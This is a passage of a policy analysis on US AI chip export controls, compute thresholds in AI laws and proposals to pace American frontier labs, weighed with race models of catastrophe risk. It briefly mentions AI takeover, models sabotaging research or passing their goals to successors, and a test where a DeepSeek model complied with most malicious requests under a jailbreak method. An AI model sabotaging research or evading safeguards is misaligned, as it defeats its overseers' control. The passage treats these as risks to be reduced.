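The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. According to BIS, they limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. A year later, BIS extended the controls to some less powerful chips and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, it also added licence requirements for about 40 other countries to stop China from getting chips through them. In December 2024, BIS tightened the equipment rules again. It also put 140 more organisations on its trade blacklist, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

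Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let 18 allies buy chips without limit and capped sales to most other countries (Crouse, 2025, *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs*). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it also loosened the controls on China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip there case by case. Its conditions cap a chip's sales to China at half its US sales and forbid sellers to divert factory capacity from American customers.

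Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips without buying them. The 2023 rule barred exports to other countries on behalf of Chinese companies but did not mention renting, so data centre operators in Southeast Asia could buy the chips and sell time on them to Chinese customers. The Carnegie Endowment says Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly this way.

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule against this practice. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives companies from China, Macau or 21 other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip when it came out in 2022, has a TPP of 15,832, so the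 limit is about 758 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one. If a data centre's operator will not name its customers, the exporter must assume that the sale needs a licence unless the exporter can resolve the doubt.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes an exemption for American companies that report their shipments. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

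The rule does not cover data centres inside the US, where the Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies are probably also renting chips. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and it supported a bill to give it the power to regulate remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed such a bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has not.

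The US therefore has three kinds of control, which work at different speeds:

| Control on | What it reduces | When the effect arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | Use of chips that already run abroad | Within months, if data centres stop serving Chinese customers |
| Chip sales | Growth of China's own stock | Over a year or more, because the chips it already has keep working |
| Chipmaking equipment | The number and quality of chips China can make | After several years, because factories take years to build and equip |

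### How much compute China would lose

The best evidence that the controls hurt China is the weakness of its alternative to Nvidia. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. The researchers measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, estimated how much electricity the site could use, and inferred the number of chips partly from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* concludes that Chinese data centres are short of chips rather than electricity.

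One site is weak evidence of China's total compute, because Chinese companies also use chips that they import, smuggle or rent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute at the time. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that China will have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents of compute in 2026, including 1 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. For 2027 it forecasts 8.8 million, including 2.8 million rented. The rented share would rise from just over a fifth to about a third. The institute published the forecast with a call for tighter rules, so it is a reasonable baseline for judging the new rule.

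If the November rule removed all the rented compute and Chinese companies could not replace it, they would lose 32 percent of their compute in 2027. With a β of 0.5, which means research speed rises with the square root of compute, their research would slow by 17 percent. With a β of 0.7, it would slow by 24 percent. If they kept half the rented compute through licences, small providers or American data centres, the slowdown would be 8 to 11 percent.

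The estimate assumes that research and other uses lose compute in the same proportion. The loss could be worse for the best labs than for the average company, since Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on rented chips. But the two companies could move that training to chips in China and serve fewer customers.

Controls on every route could do more. The Institute for Progress expects US-designed chips to provide about 65 percent of China's compute in 2027. Losing all of that compute would slow research by 41 percent if β is 0.5. Enforcement would achieve less than this in 2027, because smugglers would still get some chips into China and China will keep the chips it already has.

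### What happens to the chips China cannot buy

If factories are making all the chips they can, other customers will buy the chips that China cannot buy. The ban on diverting factory capacity from American customers suggests that the US government thinks customers are competing for supply.

American labs would then advance slightly faster. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the US and 10 percent in China. If the US had also received China's share, it would have had 14 percent more compute and its research would have gone about 7 percent faster, again assuming a β of 0.5. A milestone two years away would arrive about six weeks sooner, and an 18-month takeoff would be about a month shorter.

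The true effect is probably smaller. China's tenth includes chips it made itself, which no American lab would have bought, and customers in Europe or the Gulf would take some of the rest. If Nvidia could make more chips, sales to China would hardly affect the American supply. Still, the controls delay Chinese AI but may bring the first very capable system slightly sooner, so someone who values time before takeoff should not credit them with delaying AI overall.

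The controls could also create an overhang in China, which Washington could release by lifting them. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers the sale of three million H200s in one year, which is more computing power than China could produce annually until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100, so the sale would raise China's 2026 total from 4.6 to 7.6 million H100-equivalents and speed up its research by nearly 30 percent. A control that seems likely to last is therefore safer than one that the next trade deal might end, especially if that deal came during takeoff.

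### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Some critics of the controls say that restricting chips pushes Chinese labs to use compute more efficiently. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose R1 model nearly matched the best American ones on a popular ranking in early 2025. In testimony to the House committee on China, Chan wrote that scarce compute, scarce capital and government policy have led the Chinese industry to concentrate on efficient models. If so, the controls may slow China less than we would expect from the loss of chips.

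Anthropic's *2028* (2026) disputes this. Anthropic is an American lab competing with Chinese ones, so it would benefit from tighter controls, but its argument can be judged separately from that interest. Finding better algorithms takes compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, so a lab with few chips may want efficiency more but be less able to achieve it.

Anthropic adds that some of the apparent efficiency comes from distillation, in which Chinese labs train their models on the answers of American ones and so copy abilities without repeating the research. The labs have also used chips that the US meant to keep from them. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that a former OpenAI researcher found that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200 and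 barred from export to China.

Nobody has observed what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips, so its success cannot settle the dispute. Limited revenue could also explain the push for efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would have had to economise even without controls. American labs also want efficient algorithms, which would save them billions of dollars.

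If Chinese labs lose all their rented compute and slow by 17 percent, scarcity would have to make their research about 21 percent more productive to cancel the loss. A smaller gain would offset only part of it. If the labs publish their methods, as DeepSeek has, American labs can apply them to far more chips, which would preserve the American lead but shorten timelines for everyone.

### Whether the controls build a rival supply chain

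Controls may also help Huawei by giving it customers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says Chinese developers prefer Western chips but would use domestic ones, despite some drawbacks, when Western chips are hard to get. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, due in 2027, mainly on Huawei's chips. The Chinese government has also told new data centres that receive state money to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

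Extra customers do little for Huawei while it cannot make enough chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor. American controls restrict China's access to both this memory and the machines that make it. Epoch AI estimates that by 2028 Nvidia will still have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's output, which agrees with Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's share could fall to around 1 percent without foreign memory.

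Anthropic also points out that China began its main programmes for chip independence years before the controls. This weakens the claim that the controls caused the effort, though they may have increased it. The strongest version of the claim is about the 2030s. The memory gap is narrowing, and Huawei plans to start stacking circuits vertically in 2030 to make up for its older manufacturing methods. If that worked, China could have a supply of chips that no foreign government could interrupt.

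Chip controls send customers to Huawei, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many it can serve. A policy that blocked Nvidia's sales but let China buy the machines to make replacements would be the most likely to create an independent rival. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that one Senate bill would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

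The controls probably have little effect on the number of competitors at first, but they may later add a rival with its own chip supply chain. On the AI Futures Project's timelines, that supply chain would come too late to matter much before takeoff. If the Automated Coder is ten or fifteen years away, the rival supply chain could matter more than any effect the controls have now.

### From slower research to a longer lead

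Slowing Chinese research by 17 percent would not make the lead 17 percent longer, because much of China's progress comes from the US. Gan models this by giving the follower two sources of progress:

follower's speed = *a* + *δ* × *G*

Here *a* is the speed of the lagging country's own research, *G* is the gap in capability between the two countries, and *δ* is the fraction of that gap the lagging country closes each month by diffusion. Chip controls reduce *a*, while better security at American labs and measures against distillation reduce *δ*.

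If the leader halts and *a* is constant, the follower draws level after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

months. This is the earlier catch-up formula in another form, with *u* = *δG* / *a*. For a six-month lead that takes 12 months to close, *u* is about 3.9 and *δ* about 0.13.

Losing all the rented compute would raise *T* from 12 months to about 13.2, and losing every US-designed chip would raise it to about 15.3. Halving either *a* or *δ* would raise *T* to about 16 months, so from this starting point, cutting either by the same proportion has about the same effect. But if β is 0.5, halving *a* with chip controls would require removing three-quarters of China's research compute.

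The model also covers a leader that slows down instead of stopping. A leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research will never lose its lead, because the follower cannot overtake it by copying. Chip controls slow the follower's research, so the leader can advance more slowly and still stay ahead. Anthropic notes that distillation also requires some compute, so chip controls may reduce *δ* as well as *a*, a benefit that Gan's formula leaves out.

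Gan infers that diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start, but has not measured it. For a rough check, the Institute for Progress estimates that the US has about 16 times as much compute for training, yet leads by only about six and a half months. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that the institute thinks the lead would be about 13 months without distillation.

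This supports the view that copying matters a great deal, but the compute figure also suggests that Gan's follower is too weak. The follower does its own research only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. With a sixteenth of American compute (about 6 percent) and a β of 0.5, China could do research at a quarter of the American speed instead of an eighth. In a version of Gan's model with nearly that ratio, a halted leader stays ahead for only about nine months. The 12-month figure may therefore overstate how long the US would stay ahead, and a president who relied on it could stop for too long.

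### What the extra months are worth

In Gan's fuller model, research speeds up as compute grows and AI improves. Gan assumes that the leader pauses capability research at the start of takeoff, moves the freed compute into safety research, and resumes before the follower catches up. The table shows the risk of catastrophe from either country's AI.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Risk if the leader pauses for 12 months | Risk if it pauses as long as its lead allows |
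|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29 percent | 29 percent |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 28 percent | 24 percent |
| Own research a quarter slower | 13.5 months | 28 percent | 24 percent |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 25 percent | 18 percent |

Slowing China's own research by a quarter lowers the risk by about five percentage points, but about four of those depend on the US using the extra month and a half for a longer pause to work on safety. Halving diffusion lowers the risk by about 11 points, of which about seven depend on a longer pause. These figures do not show that security works better than chip controls, because halving diffusion is a bigger change than slowing research by a quarter.

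Every figure in the table also assumes that the leader pauses for at least a year. In this model, the risk is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed and 75 percent if the leader races alone. Without a pause, then, even removing the follower completely would lower the risk by only five percentage points.

Whether the leader would use its lead to slow down is a political question. A bigger lead removes one excuse for hurrying, but American labs also compete with one another, and a government that had worked to get ahead might be reluctant to give up its advantage. Chip controls would therefore be more valuable if combined with a domestic rule that can slow the American labs.

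The danger might also continue after the leader completes takeoff. For the main results, Gan assumes that the first country to finish ends the risk from both, for example by using its AI to stop dangerous projects elsewhere. If the follower instead completes its own takeoff, the baseline risk is 94 percent, because the follower does less safety research. Matching the leader's rate of safety research would lower the risk to 62 percent, and adopting half of the leader's safety discoveries on top of its own would lower it to 47 percent. Someone who doubts that the first country to finish could or should stop everyone else's projects has a strong reason to favor sharing safety research with China, and to worry if controls make that harder.

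### The lead that Anthropic wants

Anthropic argues for tighter controls by describing two versions of 2028. In the first, the US has closed the gaps in its controls, stopped most distillation, and sold American AI widely abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the second, Chinese labs have kept their access to American chips and models and are only a few months behind. China's government uses AI for repression and hacking, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

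Much of this concerns who holds power, which the months in Gan's model do not capture. Anthropic fears that AI could replace the police and officials that authoritarian governments now need, making repression much easier to sustain. Someone who shares this fear would see keeping China away from the frontier as a benefit even if the US never pauses, while someone equally worried about domination by the US or an American company would see it as removing a check on American power.

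Anthropic also argues that a close race would make both sides less careful. It says only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common method of evading safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The test supports the claim that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but it is weaker evidence of whether their developers could keep a far more capable AI under control.

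The first scenario does not include a pause. The US uses its lead to set international rules, strengthen its cyber defences and negotiate from strength, while its labs keep releasing more capable models. These may be good uses of the lead, but most of the risk reduction in Gan's table comes from pausing. Cutting off all rented compute adds about a month to catch-up time, so the lead Anthropic wants would also require much stricter enforcement on chips and success against distillation. That lead would put China outside a one-year cutoff for the frontier, which an extra month or two would not.

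### Whether superintelligence is near

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues for looser controls on the ground that a lead of a year or two is valuable only if something decisive happens during it. If AI will soon reach superintelligence, being first could bring a lasting advantage, and a strict blockade might make sense. If progress is slow, China will catch up anyway, and the controls will mainly have given American companies' largest foreign market to Huawei. Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser when the controls began, likewise wrote that much depends on whether AI accelerates or stalls.

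The February 2026 commentary then concluded that scaling had "hit a wall" and that the controls should loosen. The claim about scaling is now out of date. Two months later, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and combine software flaws by itself. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as they averaged per month in 2025.

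The conditional argument still holds, and it now favours strict controls more than it did. But it is incomplete because it assumes that reaching superintelligence first is the whole benefit. If superintelligence is near and nobody yet knows how to control it, a country that reaches it first without using its lead for safety may be the first to lose control of it.

Brookings also says the controls do not work well, citing a capable coding model that the Chinese company Zhipu built entirely on domestic chips. The model shows that Huawei's chips are usable, but production estimates suggest that China does not have enough of them to train and serve many such models.

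### Whether controls are a form of racing

The strongest objection from people worried about AI risk is that controls make China race harder. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others do. A racing state avoids anything that would slow its own labs and tries to slow its competitors' labs. Chip controls fit the second part of that description.

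They begin by explaining why racing is attractive. Suppose two states each get 3 units of benefit if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these payoffs are wrong because racing makes catastrophe more likely for the winner too, and AGI may not bring the complete domination that makes winning look so valuable. Besides AI takeover and war, they warn of a series of smaller disruptions that together overwhelm society, and a gradual transfer of power to AIs that each do what their users want. These can happen long after someone has won the race. They recommend cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, because a state can influence whether its rival races. Racing might still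 make sense against a rival that is certain to race.

The evidence on China's intentions is mixed. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry care more about efficiency, adoption and robots than about AGI, although DeepSeek and Alibaba talk of building it. Anthropic describes China's government as determined to lead. After the November rule, China's foreign ministry accused the US of economic coercion and promised to respond. The response could be a trade measure with no effect on AI risk, or a decision to treat AGI as a national project, which would be far more serious.

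The objection is weaker against controls that accompany American restraint. A government that slows its rival so that it can slow its own labs without falling behind is not racing on this definition, because it is not trying to get to AGI faster. Convincing China of this would be difficult, because the controls look much the same whether the US plans to slow down or speed up. A public commitment by the US to limit its own labs would be more persuasive than a statement of good intentions.

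### The beliefs that decide the sign

Suppose controls slow Chinese research by a quarter, which with a β of 0.5 means removing 44 percent of its research compute. If the US pauses for as long as its lead allows, Gan's model gives a benefit of about five points. Against that, the high estimate was that chips going to American labs would shorten the time before takeoff by six weeks and takeoff itself by a month. At the invented rule's weights of 0.3 and 0.5 points per month, that adds about one point of risk. If the benefit is zero without a pause, the controls break even if the chance of a pause is one in five. If Chinese retaliation or a greater chance of war adds another point of risk, the chance has to be two in five. The weights are only illustrative, but the calculation shows that the most important forecast is whether the US would pause.

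Chip export controls look beneficial on balance to someone who expects takeoff within a few years, thinks the US would use a longer lead for safety, and expects the winner to be able to contain dangerous projects elsewhere. They also look beneficial to someone who mainly fears Chinese domination and trusts American institutions to restrain whoever wins, even without a pause.

Chip export controls look negative overall to someone who expects American labs to race regardless and the controls to turn a cautious China into a determined competitor. Long timelines can also make the controls negative, if the lost sales help Huawei become independent before takeoff begins. Someone may also oppose the controls because they believe a second power at the frontier is the main protection against domination by the first.

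Many people will be unsure whether export controls are good on balance. Someone may expect short timelines, which favour controls, but doubt that the US government would ever pause AI development, which removes most of the benefit they expect from controls. Evidence about American policy, such as whether Congress passes a law that allows regulators to slow the leading labs, would help that person much more than better estimates of Huawei's output.

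Which control to prioritize also depends on when takeoff happens. If takeoff is a year or two away, new equipment rules will come too late to change the lead, but limits on rented chips and distillation could still change it. If takeoff is ten years away, this year's rented chips will be obsolete by then, and the equipment rules will matter most.

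## Assessing compute thresholds and domestic limits on pace

Chip controls are most useful if the US also has a rule that can slow its own labs, which it does not yet have. The AI laws now in force rely on compute thresholds, set as a number of arithmetic operations used in training. Crossing a threshold triggers duties, such as publishing a safety plan, but the developer may still train a model of any size. A cap forbids development beyond some line or limits how fast labs may advance, so it can change timelines, takeoff speed and the number of competitors all at once. Threshold duties delay labs very little, although critics of regulation often describe both thresholds and caps as slowing AI.

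### What the laws require in late 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose models may pose a "systemic risk", and sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. According to Tech Jack Solutions, these duties apply to models released since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Euronews (2025) reported a complaint from the industry group CCIA that the original proposal did not raise the "outdated" threshold. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists fewer overlapping duties for makers of machinery among the final changes.

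California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and sets a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Every developer above the threshold must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

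Other states are following. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, while Congress has passed none of the federal proposals. California has also created rules for AI auditors, but developers do not have to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An order by Governor Gavin Newsom raises the possibility of stricter rules, including verifiers inside the labs and a "kill switch". The Trump administration, however, wants a uniform national policy, which could override SB 53.

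Both thresholds are low by current standards. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format most common in training. If chips run at 40 percent of that speed, a training run could reach California's threshold in about five weeks at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, and in two and a half days at SpaceX's Colossus 2. A low threshold does little harm if it only triggers reporting, because the result is that more developers file reports. As a cap, it would ban training runs that the largest labs could finish in a few days.

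### Why ordinary safety rules barely slow anyone

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the cost of the rules that California, New York and one proposed federal bill have in common. It first considers the cost of testing whether a model can hack infrastructure or help make biological weapons. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, have budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allows $25 million for a large company's tests, about a thousandth of a low estimate for training GPT-6. People at the labs suggested that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent of training costs. Alexander adds another 1 percent for the audits and chip tracking that campaigners might ask for next.

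When compute doubles every six months, a lab whose training costs rise by 2 percent reaches a given training run size about five days late. By Alexander's figures, the US started with about ten times China's compute, so the rules would reduce the ratio to about 9.8.

A side effect could outweigh a loss of five days. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, reducing the chance of one by about three percentage points would more than make up for the five days, on average. Alexander adds that chip tracking could reduce smuggling, that American rules could help officials in China who want similar ones, and that modest rules now might prevent an overreaction after an accident. On this view, it is too early to know whether such rules slow the US or speed it up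 relative to China.

The conclusion holds only if the rules add little to the cost of training. Alexander accepts that the estimate could be ten times too low and that several such burdens might add up. Ten rules that each added 10 percent would double the cost of training and set labs back six months, about the length of the whole American lead. Safety work that delays training sets a lab back more than one such rule would. Anthropic voluntarily postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

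### What happens below a cap

A bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Milder limits could cap the size of training runs, the capability of models, or how much capability may rise each year.

Suppose a US law forbids any training run larger than today's largest. The leading lab stops at that limit, but its researchers keep finding better methods, so models trained at the limit keep improving. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year, after three years a run at the limit achieves what would have taken eight times the compute when the law passed. The law therefore delays each milestone but doesn't prevent it, unless regulators lower the limit or restrict capability directly.

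Meanwhile, other labs catch up. A lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute needs four doublings to match today's largest run, which takes two years at the recent rate. The philosopher Toby Ord, who favours a moratorium on superintelligence, warns that a moratorium could leave many actors just below the threshold, ready to race when the moratorium lifts. They would start almost level and with an overhang of unused compute. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the winner can take precautions only because it has a lead, so a race from a tie is especially dangerous. An American law does not bind foreign labs, so they would not have to wait for the cap to lift.

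Ord also sees how the opposite could happen. A long moratorium might come to seem normal and discourage investors from paying for chips that labs cannot use. Governments could also restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause partly because a pause implies that development resumes automatically. A ban that lasts until society decides to end it gives labs no expiry date to prepare for.

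### Whether rules keep newcomers out

Regulation could also reduce the number of competitors, because fixed costs are hardest on small companies. Testing that costs $25 million adds 0.1 percent to the cost of a $25 billion training run but 25 percent to that of a $100 million one. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports a similar complaint from David Sacks, an investor who has served as the White House's AI adviser. He said a draft bill by Anthropic, which sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups.

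A second test, based on the developer's size, can prevent much of this. Anthropic's framework covers a developer only if it builds very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test matters because some wealthy labs have no revenue. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* gives the example of Ilya Sutskever's lab, Safe Superintelligence, which would escape the heavier duties under a test based on revenue alone.

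Compliance costs mainly discourage small developers far from the frontier, while a cap lets well-funded followers catch up to it. A single law could therefore leave fewer AI startups and more frontier labs. The number of frontier labs matters more for the dangers of racing and war. But someone who mainly fears concentrated power has reason to worry about losing startups too, since one of them might have become an independent check on the leaders.

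### Four ways to slow American labs

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four options for slowing the US frontier without waiting for an international agreement.

| Option | Example setting | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | Labs can generate training data in advance and keep making existing models more efficient |
| Compute floors | At least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Safety research can also improve capabilities |
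| Lag on research models | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | About 1 percent existential risk per company per month | The limit depends on assessors' judgement |

The group would start with the pause because it needs the least preparation. It would then introduce either the floors or the lag, and move to the risk ceiling once assessors are ready. The group considers the ceiling the best option if governments can run it well.

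Compute floors leave at most 5 percent of compute for capability research. Labs would have to publish the results of their safety research and most of its code, so a lab that secretly did capability research under the safety label would help its competitors. The group still assumes that some safety work advances capabilities, adding the equivalent of another 5 percent of compute to capability research. By Gan's formulas, the floors would lengthen an 18-month takeoff to about 33 months without this contribution and 28 months with it.

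The lag addresses AI's contribution to its own improvement. It would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals, and the public could probably use models before labs used them for AI research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports a shorter version. The Straits Times reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days before labs use a new model to improve later ones, and that Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes speed limits among five principles for legislation, though it calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

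The table compares these periods using Gan's formulas for a full-speed takeoff, in which research with the final model is ten times as productive as research with the first.

| Age of the newest model that labs may use | How much slower research is at the start of takeoff | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 percent | 27 percent |
| 90 days | 7 percent | 69 percent |
| Nine months | 17 percent | 85 percent |

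The last column overstates the effect, because a lag would slow takeoff and so narrow the gap between new and old models. But a lag would still have little effect at first and a large effect when models are improving quickly. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, partly because people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development should expect the rule to be only a small burden.

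The risk ceiling needs outside assessors with as much access to each company as its employees have. The AI Futures Project starts from an acceptable total risk of about 40 percent, the level it thinks the US could achieve without falling behind China. That is a total hazard of 0.51, which three companies would reach in 17 months if each ran a risk of 1 percent a month. If the ceiling stretched takeoff to 30 months and all three stayed at a 1 percent limit, the total risk would be 59 percent. A monthly ceiling therefore limits the total risk only if regulators tighten it as takeoff lengthens. The group says the early stages of takeoff might carry less risk than the later ones, so it would set the monthly maximum above the 1 percent average.

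### How slowing the US also slows China

The usual objection to all four options is that China would win the race. The AI Futures Project answers that China would slow down too, since its labs would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. China might also adopt similar rules for its own safety. If it did not, the US could limit its labs' pace for a while and let them speed up again when China came close to catching up.

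Gan's model includes the copying part of this argument. If the leader uses only 0.85 percent of its compute for capability research, its takeoff lasts 47 months, and the follower catches up only at the end. If the leader uses less, the follower can overtake it. If American labs shared a rule that didn't account for China, the rule would set the share at 0.06 percent, and the follower would take the lead after about 14 months.

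Keeping the lead is not enough to keep people safe, because the rival's models also become more dangerous as it advances. Gan therefore tested pacing rules in a model where the rival keeps racing and does half as much for safety as the leader. For the leader alone, both of the rules that work mainly late in takeoff reduce the risk of causing a catastrophe, from 75 percent to 65 percent with a risk ceiling and to 68 percent with a lag. The next table adds the rival. Its middle columns show how much of the global risk comes from each country's AI, assuming that the first country to complete takeoff ends the danger from both.

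| Rule for the leader | Global risk | From the leader | From the rival | Global risk if both complete takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 percent | 67 | 13 | 99 percent |
| Risk ceiling | 97 percent | 49 | 47 | 99 percent |
| Lag on research models | 87 percent | 51 | 36 | 97 percent |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71 percent | 53 | 18 | 96 percent |
| 25 percent of compute for safety, no slowdown | 57 percent | 41 | 16 | 99 percent |
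| Compute floors, 5 percent left for capability research | 41 percent | 11 | 31 | 86 percent |
| Compute floors, 0.85 percent left for capability research | 67 percent | 4 | 64 | 67 percent |

The ceiling and the lag make the leader's own AI less likely to cause the catastrophe but the rival's AI much more likely to. Both rules let the leader advance quickly at first, so the rival has plenty to copy. They then slow the leader near the end, when the rival can catch up. Two countries then have highly dangerous models for months, and one of them has done much less safety research. Compute floors slow the leader from the start, which leaves the rival less to copy.

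Safety research accounts for much of the benefit of the floors. Moving compute from customers to safety research, with no slowdown, lowers the global risk from 80 to 57 percent. If the leader instead slows down but keeps only its usual 5 percent for safety, the best constant pace also leaves a 57 percent risk. Combining the slower pace with the extra safety research lowers the risk to 41 percent.

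These results do not directly test the AI Futures Project's ceiling of 1 percent a month, because Gan's ceiling must be looser. Gan's ceiling leaves the leader with a 65 percent risk, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.05. At 1 percent a month, that hazard would take nearly nine years to accumulate, and the rival would finish long before then. Gan's ceiling also stays fixed, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax its ceiling if China accelerated.

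### Slowing early or slowing late

The AI Futures Project prefers the risk ceiling to the floors partly because it wants most of the extra time to come late in takeoff. By then the models are more dangerous, so haste is riskier, and they can also help more with safety research and governance. It objects that fixed shares of compute add most of their time while capabilities are still low.

Gan's formulas support this. With 5 percent of compute left for capability research, the first half of the capability scale takes about 29 months instead of 15, while the second half takes four months instead of three. So 14 of the 15 extra months fall in the first half, yet the floors do far better than either late rule in Gan's test.

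The disagreement is partly about what safety researchers can do with weaker models. Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout takeoff, which removes one of the main reasons to wait for stronger models before slowing down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) takes an intermediate position, arguing that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because studying that year's models to learn about advanced AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But Amodei considers current models very informative and thinks an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

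The best time to pause also depends on the length of takeoff. Gan finds that if a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the leader's best pause with safety research starts in month 15 rather than at the beginning. That pause leaves a global risk of 49 percent, compared with 29 percent in the shorter takeoff. A regulator who expects a slow takeoff therefore has some reason to delay the pause, though not until the end.

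The remaining disagreement is about whether the rival can follow. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that if labs cannot prevent theft and copying, spending more time at low capability may be better because it leaves competitors less to take. Slowing late is most attractive if the rival cannot follow, either because the labs' security is good or because the rival has accepted limits of its own.

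### If the danger outlasts the race

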